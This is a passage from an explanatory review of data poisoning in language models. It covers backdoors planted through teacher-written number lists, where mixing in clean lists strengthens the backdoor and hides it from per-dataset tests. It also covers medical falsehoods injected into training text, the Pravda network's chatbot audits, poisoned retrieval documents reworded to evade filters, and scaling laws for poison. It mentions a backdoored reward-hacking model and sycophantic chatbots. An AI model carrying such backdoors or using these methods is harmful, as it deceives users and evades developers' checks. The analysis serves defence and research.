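| 1,000 | 52% | 37% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 73% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 76% |

Without clean data, the task and the trigger, a name, always occur together, so the model learns the easier explanation and attributes nearly all of the German influence to the task. This has no effect in conversation, because a question about the weather, for example, doesn't involve listing numbers. Clean lists contain the task without any German influence, so each one makes it harder for the model to attribute the influence to the task. The model instead comes to attribute it to the name, which can appear in any conversation.

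Solving for g gives

g = 1 / (1 + 1,500/p + 1,500/(50 + n))

g stays below 1/(1 + 1,500/p) however large n becomes. That limit is 77 percent for 5,000 poisoned lists but only 25 percent for 500, so clean data cannot make up for too little poison. Unrelated data does not count towards n because it contains neither the task nor the trigger.

The trigger is essential in this account. When the researchers removed the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. *Homeopathic Learning* also cites a 2025 study in which Simon Schrodi and colleagues examined subliminal learning without a trigger. In that study, clean data weakened the poison, and taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated the effect.

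Measurements of Qwen's activations agree with the account. In the student trained on the mixture, the trigger name shifted activations about 80 percent as far towards German as an instruction to answer in German did. In a student trained on poison alone, the shift was 14 percent with the name and 7 percent with other names, too little to show in its answers.

The regression fits other results less well. If the clean lists match the poisoned ones perfectly, it predicts a peak at a poison rate of 50 percent, but the peak in the experiments was at 30 to 35 percent. The regression would reproduce that result only if each clean list counted as a fifth to a third of a perfect match, which seems low for lists that answer the same kind of request. It also predicts that poison alone never works, but Gemma learned to answer the trigger name in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean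 ones.

### Where the effect stops

Dilution helps the attack only up to a point. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen did not learn the backdoor from 400 poisoned lists but began to learn it at about 500. With 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor. German answers peaked at 10 and 24 percent in two runs with 25,000 clean lists, but at 0 and 2 percent in two runs with 200,000. The poison was probably spread too thinly in the larger runs, where a training batch of 128 examples contained less than one poisoned list on average. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the peak stayed between 42 and 62 percent even with 400,000 clean ones. The researchers did not test pretraining, where clean text would outnumber the poison by far more.

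The clean data also has to resemble the poison. When general instructions and answers replaced all the clean number lists, the student never answered in German. The resemblance could be looser in the reward-hacking experiment, where general instructions raised the share of misaligned answers to 9.7 percent, but school maths problems did not raise it.

Nearly all the language-model runs trained *adapters*, small sets of added parameters, and left the original parameters unchanged. This is a common way to fine-tune and takes relatively little computing power. Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of this method, because in their experiments the effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the parameters. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, all nine Gemma students trained without adapters learned the German backdoor from a mixture,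 although six later lost it. The effect therefore seems to be more than an artefact of adapters, but training all the parameters does appear to make it less stable. Both language models in *Homeopathic Learning* were small, and no independent group seems to have repeated the dilution experiments yet.

### Why testing each dataset alone is not enough

A cautious developer might fine-tune a trial model on each new dataset and reject any that makes the model misbehave. The German teacher's 5,000 lists would pass this test. If the developer then combined them with ordinary number lists from another source, the finished model would have a backdoor, although neither dataset produces one alone. The attacker would not need to supply the ordinary lists if the developer already had similar ones.

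Mixing poisoned examples with ordinary ones can also hide poison that testing the poisoned examples separately would catch. When the researchers trained Qwen on examples of risky financial advice, it gave misaligned answers to all kinds of questions. They then trained it on a mixture of 6,000 such examples, marked with an arbitrary tag, and 30,000 ordinary ones. It gave misaligned answers 39 to 44 percent of the time when the tag was present and at most 3.6 percent of the time otherwise, no more often than the original model. Testing the finished mixture is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because an ordinary test would not include the tag.

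A better test would be to find features that are common in one dataset and rare in the others, such as a name, a template or a system prompt, and then include them in prompts to the finished model. An approximate match to the trigger may be enough to raise suspicion. In the reward-hacking experiment, an instruction that resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers 9.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent in the untrained model. This test would have made the German poison easy to spot, because all 5,000 prompts contained the same name, but an attacker could choose a feature that stands out less.

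Developers could also remove such features or make them uniform before combining datasets. *Homeopathic Learning* suggests this but does not test it. It would leave no feature that could serve as a trigger, but it would also discard information the model may need, such as which system prompt an answer was following.

The findings of Blank and colleagues suggest that an auditor could also test whether a steering vector for some trait makes a model better at predicting a batch of number lists. If it does, a teacher with that trait may have written them. The auditor would need the same model as the teacher and would have to guess the trait in advance, so the test could confirm a suspicion but could not show that a dataset is clean.

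The problem can also arise without an attacker. Some developers train several specialised models and then teach a single model to imitate them all. If the accounting specialist, for example, had an unwanted habit, its outputs would act as poison with accounting as the trigger, and the other specialists' outputs would supply the contrast. *Homeopathic Learning* raises this possibility but does not test it. A developer who evaluated the combined model on everything except accounting would miss the habit.

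## False claims on the web: a medical experiment and the Pravda network

A backdoor affects only people whose input contains the trigger, but a false claim can reach anyone who asks about its subject. However, the training data contains more text that contradicts a false claim than text that contradicts a backdoor. For example, many accurate texts say what a common drug is for. A medical experiment measured how little false text is enough to affect a model. Outside the laboratory, the best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots with false claims involves a network of pro-Russian websites called Pravda.

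### Medical falsehoods in a standard dataset

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. They chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, according to TechSpot. The Pile contained over 14 million references to these topics, in about 4.5 percent of its documents. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles, replaced some of the genuine text with them, and trained models on the altered collections.

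In the first versions, false text replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the material on one of the three fields. Models trained on this data repeated more falsehoods about the targeted topics and wrote more harmful statements about medical subjects the researchers had not targeted. When the researchers then replaced only 0.001 percent of all training tokens, the models were still more likely to spread medical errors than models trained on unaltered data.

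Accounts of the study differ on the size of this last effect. TechSpot reports that over 7 percent of the answers contained false information. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content after the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens. Carew, a physician who summarised the study for other doctors, gives an increase of about 5 percent with a P value of 0.038, which means that if the poison did nothing, chance would still produce a difference this large about four times in a hundred. The figures may refer to different models, or TechSpot's may be a total and the others an increase. Either way, the effect at the lowest dose is small and the statistical evidence is modest. Carew also notes that the researchers used only one dataset.

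The million false tokens came from 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. For LLaMA 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, Alber and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles, which would cost under $100 to generate. This estimate assumes that false articles must still make up 0.001 percent of the training data. If their number mattered rather than their share, as with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, 2,000 might also be enough for LLaMA 2. But the share probably matters more here than for a backdoor, because a larger dataset also contains more accurate medical text that contradicts the false articles. Testing this would require adding the same 2,000 articles to datasets of different sizes.

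The $100 pays only for the writing. The researchers put their articles straight into the dataset, but a real attacker would have to publish them where a crawler finds them and get them past the developers' filters. NYU Langone, the medical centre where several of the researchers work, describes how an attacker could hide a false article in a web page so that a crawler copies it but visitors don't see it. Its example is an invented study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. NYU Langone also says the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, which is misleading because the attack was a simulation on the Pile.

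The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. Part of the reason may be that few benchmark questions concern the poisoned topics. If 1 percent of the questions do, and the model gets 5 percentage points more of those wrong, its overall score falls by only 0.05 points. But this cannot be the whole explanation, since the models also wrote more harmful statements about other medical subjects. These benchmarks test whether a model can find the accepted answer to an exam question, and a model may be able to do that and still make false statements when it writes freely. According to TechSpot, rewording the prompts and fine-tuning the models on instructions did not fix them.

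### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues propose checking the model's answers against a biomedical *knowledge graph*, without changing the model. A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between named things, such as a drug linked to a disease by the relation "treats". Software picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks for the claimed links in the graph. If an answer recommends a diabetes drug for malaria and the graph contains no such link, the software flags it.

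The check caught 91.9 percent of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7 percent. If R is the share of harmful passages caught and P the share of flagged passages that really are harmful, then

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A recall of 0.919 and an F1 score of 0.857 imply a precision of about 0.80, so roughly one in five flagged passages was a false alarm. That share depends on how many of the tested passages were harmful. Harmful passages should be rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

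NYU Langone says that the check runs in nearly real time on consumer-grade hardware and works with any model. It can also catch a falsehood whether it comes from poisoned training data, a bad web page or a hallucination. But it can judge only claims that can be expressed as a link in the graph, and it can't distinguish a sound new treatment that nobody has yet added from a false one. Somebody also has to keep the graph up to date. TechSpot points out that even PubMed, a curated database of medical research, contains treatments that doctors have since abandoned.

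News is harder to check in this way, because no reference work can list an event on the day somebody claims it happened.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network ("pravda" is Russian for "truth"), also known as Portal Kombat, has about 150 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine. The network republishes material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and officials rather than writing its own articles.

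In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than to persuade people directly. It called this tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model). *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), concludes that the network almost certainly aims to shape models' answers. It adds that the sites' setup makes them easy for crawlers to copy, partly because they publish sitemaps, which list a site's pages.

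The evidence of intent is circumstantial. Ordinary news sites also publish sitemaps to appear in search results, and a propagandist might produce millions of cheap articles just to rank well in Google. The network could affect chatbots whatever its purpose, and audits of their answers have produced different estimates of how much it does.

### One answer in three, or one in twenty

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the first widely cited audit, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). It reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. According to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*, the chatbots debunked the claims 48 percent of the time and gave no real answer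 in the remaining cases.

In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported much lower figures. Of the answers they collected, 5 percent repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites.

| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok) |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13 |
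| Answers that repeated false claims | 33% | 5% |
| Other answers reported | 48% debunked the claim | 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites |

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference. According to the German broadcaster DW, the NewsGuard audit used three prompts for each claim. One asked neutrally whether the claim was true, one assumed it was, and one imitated someone who wanted text that spread it. With fifteen claims and ten chatbots, that made 450 answers, 300 of them to prompts that pushed towards the falsehood. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request has a real fault, but this shows little about what happens when someone asks an honest question. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions, such as whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump.

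The audits also took place at different times. Sadeghi and Blachez tested claims that the network had spread up to February 2025, some of them quite new. Alyukov and colleagues submitted their paper in June and reused some of NewsGuard's questions. By then, fact-checkers had had time to write about the claims, and NewsGuard's report was on the web for chatbots to find. According to an appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, NewsGuard's question about whether Zelensky had banned the social network Truth Social drew no references to Pravda sites. In an informal test published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot called this claim and the one about the effigy false and linked to fact-checkers. Publishing an audit may therefore make its questions easier for chatbots to answer correctly in later audits.

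In the second study, too, referring to a Kremlin-linked site is different from repeating disinformation, since an answer can refer to a site in order to debunk it. Of the answers, 8 percent referred to such sites and only 5 percent repeated disinformation, so at least 3 percent referred to a site without repeating disinformation.

NewsGuard's other audits make the 33 percent figure hard to interpret. In *March 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, 11 chatbots repeated false claims about topics in the news 30.9 percent of the time. That is close to the figure for claims from the Pravda network, so the 33 percent may reflect a general weakness of chatbots rather than the network's success. In *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24 percent of the time, counting non-answers as failures. By the same measure,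 the failure rate in the audit that found the 33 percent was about 52 percent. The rate may have fallen because chatbots improved or because the claims were easier to counter.

Alyukov and colleagues blame *data voids*, subjects on which little reliable text exists, so a search returns whatever there is. Manipulation can also create data voids, although their title contrasts the two. When someone invents an event, no honest reporter has written about it because it did not happen. Lawfare describes how a false story can spread through fringe outlets until its phrases are common enough for chatbots to pick up, and it distinguishes this from deliberate attempts to corrupt the models. The false ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* similarly worked on subjects that no honest user had rated.

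For an ordinary person who asks a straightforward question, 5 percent is a better guide than 33 percent, which is closer to a stress test result. But the 5 percent figure rests on only 13 prompts, and the authors call their audit preliminary. Adding one or two prompts that fall into a data void could change the figure considerably.

### Through training or through search

A false claim on a web page can reach a model's answer in two ways. A developer may train the model on the page, so that the claim affects the model's parameters. Or a chatbot with web search may find the page when someone asks a question and read it along with the question. The first is poisoning and the second is run-time manipulation, although researchers often call both poisoning.

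Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first and cited a championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating his claims. Despite the post's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page through search rather than training, since developers do not retrain their models overnight. One page was enough because nobody else had written about the subject.

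Audits of chatbot answers rarely show whether a false claim came from training data or from pages the chatbot retrieved. The Alliance for Securing Democracy takes the 33 percent figure as a sign that Pravda's articles have entered chatbots' training data, but Sadeghi and Blachez write that the network infiltrates the data chatbots retrieve. The figure is consistent with both explanations. It is also consistent with sycophancy, in which a chatbot that has never encountered a Pravda page agrees with a question that assumes the claim is true.

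An auditor could learn more by asking the same questions with web search on and off. If a false claim is newer than the model's training data and appears only with search on, the search supplied it. A link to a Pravda page in the answer also suggests that the claim came from search, though the model may have learned the same claim in training. To be certain, the auditor would have to remove the page from the search results and ask again, which someone using a public chatbot usually cannot do.

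In an audit published in April 2026, DFRLab looked directly at whether Pravda articles could be reaching AI models through training data. It searched the Common Crawl web archive for the English-language Pravda site and found 37 articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the archive, whose monthly releases each contain about two billion pages. Developers also filter what they take from the archive, so the articles in it may not end up in a training set.

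To find out what a model had learned, DFRLab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued word for word. The version it used had no chat training, which can hide what a model has memorised. But this model's training data end in December 2023, before most Pravda articles appeared, so DFRLab could test only older propaganda:

| Source | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
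|---|---|---|
| One article on biological laboratories in Ukraine by RT, the Russian state broadcaster | at least 17 copies in 2023 | almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | nearly 10,000 pages | no |
| Ordinary pages of Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites | pages without article text | no |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on a Glassbridge site | yes | almost word for word |

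The ordinary Glassbridge pages were empty in Common Crawl because it does not run the code that loads their text, which is also why it misses most advertisements. The press releases on the same sites were ordinary text, so Common Crawl captured them.

DFRLab concludes that somebody has already compromised the training data of language models. Its test shows that the model had memorised the RT article, but not that the model would present RT's claims as true when asked about them. The model failed to reproduce Doppelgänger's pages, but it may still have learned from them, since a model can learn a claim without memorising its wording. DFRLab also supports its warning with the 250-document experiment, but that experiment trained models to produce gibberish in response to a trigger. It did not test whether a model learns to present a claim as true when other text contradicts it. Nobody seems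 to have shown that Pravda's articles changed a model through training.

DFRLab points out that a chatbot can refuse to retrieve pages from a blacklisted domain, whereas removing a claim from a trained model requires retraining. But blacklisting has limits, because the Pravda network keeps adding domains and the same falsehoods appear on the sites it copies from, according to a NewsGuard warning quoted by Techdirt. Some have also reached more trusted sites. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project on Russian disinformation, reports that Wikipedia pages have cited sources in the network. Full retraining may not always be necessary, since fine-tuning on clean data weakened the planted preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments, though it did not help the poisoned medical models.

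*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for tools already in use that retrieve documents, hidden instructions in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. Even without hidden instructions, a model may accept false claims in the text it is given. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims when these appeared in realistic hospital notes or social-media posts.

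### From one false document to five

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, measured how the search route depends on the number of false documents. Their system turns the question and every document in a collection into lists of numbers that represent meaning, picks the 50 documents closest to the question, and has GPT-3.5 Turbo answer from them. This is *retrieval-augmented generation*, a common way to connect a model to a document collection. For each of 100 questions, the researchers added documents that supported the same false answer and were written to rank highly for that question. They also tested a filter of their own:

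| False documents per question | False answer given, no defence | False answer given, with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 47% | 8% |
| 3 | 54% | 10% |
| 4 | 64% | 6% |
| 5 | 66% | 8% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the first few documents. In a smaller test with 25 questions, 6 to 20 false documents produced the false answer 48 to 56 percent of the time, so adding more did not help the attacker. The jump from 0 to 47 percent is surprising and may not hold for other models. Perhaps the second document seems to confirm the first, but the study did not test this. The hot-dog page shows that one document can be enough when no others exist.

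The test conditions also somewhat favored the attacker. The researchers searched only a subset of Wikipedia, and the passage with the right answer was among the 50 retrieved documents only 68 percent of the time and in the top five 18 percent of the time, so many of the questions were close to data voids. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also an old model, and a newer one might weigh conflicting documents better.

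The filter first groups the retrieved documents by meaning and keeps the largest group, then discards documents that show signs of being tailored to the question. In the main test, with five false documents per question, this cut the attack success rate from 67 to 3 percent. But when the researchers reworded the false documents to evade the second step, the attack succeeded 32 percent of the time.

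An optional third step cut this to 15 percent. It has a language model answer the question using only what it learned in training, then removes documents that clearly contradict that answer. This adds 16 to 19 seconds per question. When the researchers tried ten questions about events after the model's training, the model gave no answer to any of them, so this step removed nothing, though the other two steps still removed all the false documents. The third step could do harm if the model had learned a falsehood in training, because it would then tend to discard correct documents.

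*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes another detector, which finds the words in each retrieved document that most influence the model's answer and raises an alarm if the same words recur across documents. At a balanced setting, it caught 88 percent of attacks and gave false alarms on 13 percent of clean questions. If someone attacked 10 of every 10,000 questions, the detector would catch about nine of the attacks and raise about 1,300 false alarms. The researchers therefore recommend it only for a first screening.

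It also raises false alarms when accurate sources agree. On 17 clean sets of documents in which at least three passages supported the right answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39 percent. Documents may agree because they describe the same fact or because one attacker wrote them all. Telling these cases apart requires knowing whether the sources are independent, which was also the difficulty with the thousand fake cars on Waze.

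### Poison Fountain

The people behind Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, say openly that they want to damage AI systems. They ask website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful information prepared for AI companies' crawlers to collect, according to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026). The Register, a technology news site, reported on the project about a week after it began. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes its description of the backers as "a handful of industry insiders". According to Futurism, the claim that they work for major US AI companies comes from The Register's source.

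None of these reports gives evidence that the project has harmed a model. To show harm, researchers would first need to count the participating sites and the poisoned pages that crawlers collected. They could look for those pages in Common Crawl, as DFRLab did for Pravda. They would then need to show that the pages passed a developer's filters and that a model trained with them did worse than one trained without them.

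Poison Fountain may have little effect, for two reasons. First, it seems to aim at general degradation, where the damage depends on the share of poisoned data. If the damage grew with the square of that share, as in Halder and colleagues' simplest theory, a poison rate of 0.001 percent would do a millionth of the damage of 1 percent. Second, the project has to publicise its links to recruit site owners, so AI companies can find them and block the pages.

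The prepared pages could still do more harm than this suggests if they repeated a few false claims on obscure subjects, or if a chatbot found them while searching for an answer to someone's question. Pages found by search could do harm without being in any training set.

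## How much corrupt data is enough: the cases compared

Poison Fountain would probably need to supply a sizeable share of a model's training data to do general damage, but about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that triggers gibberish in models of four sizes. In other cases, an attack's success depends on which sensors the attacker controls or how much honest data exists on the same subject.

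| Case | Who can write to the data | When the harm comes | What the attacker needs | Trigger | How it came to light | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's abusive posts | Any Twitter user | Run time; learning unproven | A count: one message could be enough | No | Tay's public posts | Field |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | Anyone who rates ChatGPT's answers | Training | Probably a share; no attack reported | No | OpenAI saw it after release | Field |
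| Invented facts planted through ratings | Anyone who rates answers | Training | A count, though more honest ratings weakened it | No | Researchers planted it | Laboratory |
| False jams on Waze | Anyone who can imitate phones | Run time | A share: most of the cars on that road | No | Researchers published their tests | Field test |
| Home intrusion detector DÏoT | Anyone who controls devices in homes | Training | A share: over 5 percent of homes for full success | Yes | Researchers planted it | Laboratory |
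| Power-grid estimates | Anyone who can alter meter data | Run time | The right meters, usually 10 of 1,122 | No | Researchers calculated it | Simulation |
| GenCast weather forecasts | Anyone who can alter observations | Run time | Slight changes across the weather grid; number of sensors unknown | No | Researchers published their tests | Laboratory |
| Company preference from web comments | Anyone who can post comments | Training | Not settled | No | Researchers planted it | Laboratory |
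| Gibberish backdoor | Anyone whose text reaches the training set | Training | A count: about 250 documents | Yes | Researchers planted it | Laboratory |
| Harmful command from an agent | Anyone whose text reaches the training set | Training | Not settled: 2,500 documents had a slight effect, about 500,000 a much larger one | Yes | Researchers planted it | Laboratory |
| German answers learned from number lists | Anyone who supplies fine-tuning data | Training | A count of about 500 lists, plus similar clean lists | Yes | Researchers planted it | Laboratory |
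| Medical falsehoods | Anyone whose text reaches the training set | Training | Probably a share; 0.001 percent had a small effect | No | Researchers planted it | Laboratory |
| Pravda network | Anyone with a website | Run time, through search; training unproven | Probably a few pages, if little else exists on the subject | No | Outside audits | Field |

None of the field cases involves a backdoor. Anyone who used Tay or GPT-4o could see the abuse or flattery, whereas researchers knew about the experimental backdoors because they had planted them. A backdoor in the field would barely affect ordinary use or tests, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none exist.

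### Why clean data sometimes helps and sometimes doesn't

A small calculation accounts for many of these differences. Suppose k poisoned examples teach a model a false answer to some kind of input, and m clean examples teach it the right answer to the same kind of input. Let w be how far the model moves towards the false answer, from 0 to 1. If training uses squared errors and a penalty of strength c for departing from the right answer, it minimises

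k × (1 − w)² + m × w² + c × w²

and the solution is

w = k / (k + m + c)

Clean examples of other kinds of input do not appear in the formula, however many there are.

The city's honest thermometers all measure the same temperature, so every honest reading counts towards m. With ten fake thermometers, 90 honest ones and no penalty, the estimate moves from 20 degrees to 21, which is 10 percent of the way to the false 30. Doubling both groups would give the same result, so the size of the error depends on the share of thermometers that are fake rather than their number.

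For a backdoor, m is close to zero because clean data almost never contain the trigger. If c is 50, a value chosen for illustration, 250 poisoned documents give w = 250/300, or 83 percent, whether the training set has a million documents or a billion.

A false claim falls between these extremes. With 250 false texts, w is 63 percent if there are 100 correct texts on the same subject, and 2 percent if there are 10,000. A lie about a common drug therefore needs far more supporting text than a lie about an event nobody else has described. Real models also carry over what they learn from one subject to another, so the formula gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

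*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, concludes from the 250-document experiment that the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their rate. That conclusion is too broad, because it fits the backdoors in that experiment but not thermometers, traffic maps or well-documented facts. The survey also cites an attack called PoisonedRAG, in which five false documents per question made a system that retrieves documents give the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time. Success there also depends on the number rather than the rate, because the search discards nearly everything unrelated to the question, however large the collection is.

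A median follows a different rule and stays reliable until half of the readings are false. Robust aggregation applies the same idea to federated learning. The power grid follows neither rule, because its software uses fixed equations and only a few readings affect the estimate for any one bus.

Two theoretical papers describe more exactly how the effectiveness of a backdoor depends on the clean data. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) proves, under simplified assumptions about the data, that the most effective trigger changes the input in the direction in which clean data varies least. If every clean picture had a black corner, for example, the model could learn nothing from clean data about how to treat a white corner. When clean data doesn't vary at all in some direction, even an arbitrarily small trigger in that direction can work. *When Stronger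 Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds the same best direction for a classifier. It also finds that beyond a certain trigger strength, the model learns the trigger less well, because the poisoned examples become so easy to classify that they have little effect on training.

Clean data can even help the attacker, as it did with the number lists. *Homeopathic Learning* therefore warns that examining training examples one at a time doesn't reliably reveal what a model will learn from them.

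### How general damage grows with the poison rate

General degradation depends on the share of data that is corrupt, but the damage is not necessarily proportional to that share. If a share e of the thermometers read 10 degrees too high, the mean of all the readings is wrong by 10e degrees and its squared error is 100e². The squared error is 1 when the share is 10 percent and 0.01, a hundredth as large, when the share is 1 percent.

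Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for any smooth training problem with a single well-defined best solution nearby.

The researchers trained five sizes of language model, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text with added examples in which a trigger preceded gibberish or French. The exponent from these runs was not a whole number, rather than 2. They measured perplexity only on clean text, which captures a side effect of backdoor training, so documents written to mislead a model in general might do more damage.

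If the proof is right, something about language models must break its assumptions. Halder and colleagues suggest that the cause is *heavy-tailed* data, in which rare, extreme values carry much of the information. They built a simplified, exactly solvable model with many separate quantities to estimate, where each example concerns only one quantity. The chance that a genuine value exceeds t is t^(−q), so extreme values are more common when q is smaller.

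The damage from corrupt data depends heavily on how many readings there are of each quantity. Suppose one thermometer in 1,000 reads 10 degrees too high. If 1,000 towns have one thermometer each, one town is wrong by 10 degrees, and the average squared error is 100/1,000 = 0.1. If every town averages 1,000 thermometers, one of them false, every town is wrong by 0.01 degrees, and the average squared error is 0.0001. Damage grows in proportion to the poison rate when data are scarce, because no correct readings offset a false one, but with the square of the poison rate when data are ample.

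Heavy tails change these exponents. To keep extreme values from dominating, training in the model cuts off values above a limit L. A low limit throws away genuine information, while a high one lets false values do more harm. Leaving out constants, the damage is

scarce data: L^(−q) + e × L²

ample data: (L^(−(q − 1)) + e × L)²

With scarce data, the two terms balance when L is e^(−1/(q + 2)), which makes the damage proportional to e^(q/(q + 2)). With ample data, the best limit is proportional to e^(−1/q) and the damage to e^(2 − 2/q). As q grows and extreme values disappear, the exponents approach 1 and 2, as in the example of the towns. For q = 4 and a poison rate of 0.001:

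| Setting | Exponent | Damage before constants | If the poison rate rises tenfold, damage rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2/3 | 0.01 | 4.6 times |
| Ample data | 3/2 | 0.00003 | 32 times |
| Smooth problem | 2 | 0.000001 | 100 times |

The last column gives the safer comparison because the unknown constants cancel out. Scarce data has the smaller exponent when q is above about 1.24 and the larger one when q is below that.

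Halder and colleagues have proved the square law for smooth problems and both exponents for their simplified model, and their simulations agree. They conjecture that the theory also applies to language models, with the length of training in place of the limit L. In their account, training first settles the parameters that strongly affect the error, and takes much longer to settle combinations that hardly affect it. The theory assumes that such combinations are common in a particular heavy-tailed way. The researchers found numerical evidence for this in one model with 168 million parameters, but they have not tested several other assumptions. They present the account only as a plausible mechanism.

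They also warn that the measured square law may not hold at the very low poison rates an outsider could realistically reach. With an exponent of 2/3 instead of 2, cutting the rate from 1 percent to 0.001 percent reduces the damage only a hundredfold instead of a millionfold. If poisoning at 1 percent does little harm, Poison Fountain would still do little at 0.001 percent, but the square law may understate that harm.

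### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about model size. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after clean fine-tuning, while Hu and colleagues found that larger agents were more likely to carry out a planted action after three stages of clean training. The experiments differed in nearly every respect:

| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
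|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Behaviour measured | Preferring one of two prepared answers about companies | Writing a harmful command |
| Trigger | None | Yes |
| Pretraining text | More for larger models | The same for all |
| Later clean training | Fine-tuning on chats and safety examples | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning |
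| Result at 0.1 percent poison | Share of the effect kept fell from 40 to 14 percent | Prompts that produced the command rose from 13.1 to 92.7 percent |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two ranges of model size barely overlap. Only two of the models that Graf and colleagues trained, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, fall within the range that Hu and colleagues tested. The larger of the two kept slightly more of the effect at all three poison rates. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it kept 14 percent of the effect and the smaller kept 4 percent. These differences amount to a point or two in the test scores and may be due to chance, but they give no sign that the effect declines as models grow within that range.

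The studies also measured different things. At the highest poison rate, Graf and colleagues found nearly the same effect in every model before fine-tuning, so the later differences must come from how much of that effect each model kept. Hu and colleagues could not make this comparison, because after pretraining their models did not know the format of an agent's conversation. Their larger models may have learned more of the poison rather than forgotten less of it. Allowing 32 tries per prompt raised their success rates but did not create the trend, since success on a single try also rose with model size.

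*Phantom Transfer* (2026) provides some evidence that larger models learn more from poison. It used 30 fine-tuning datasets of 10,000 examples, and each dataset was meant to steer a model towards a different public figure. More of these datasets had an effect on a model with 27 billion parameters than on versions with 12 or 4 billion. The study measured only the effect of the poisoned training, so it does not show how much of that effect would remain after clean training.

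The trigger may explain the rest of the difference. Clean fine-tuning can change how a model answers questions about companies because they resemble ordinary chats, but it doesn't include inputs with a trigger. If larger models learn more from every example, clean or poisoned, they would lose more of an untriggered preference and keep more of a triggered action, but nobody seems to have tested this.

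What the later training teaches also matters. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training switched off a backdoor for harmful answers at all three model sizes shown, but similar training barely weakened the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear trend with model size between 1 and 4 billion parameters. Further safety training cut the attack success rate from 56 to 6 percent in one 4-billion-parameter model but left it at about 85 percent in a 1-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model without earlier safety training ended up complying with every harmful request, with or without the trigger. Another 3-billion-parameter model had received earlier safety training but still kept a high attack success rate.

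Whether larger models suffer more general damage may depend on the poison rate. Halder and colleagues found that both the constant and the exponent in their power law rose with model size. A larger constant means more damage at high rates, but a larger exponent makes the damage fall faster as the rate drops. A large model could therefore be damaged more than a small one at a poison rate of 5 percent, but less at 0.001 percent.

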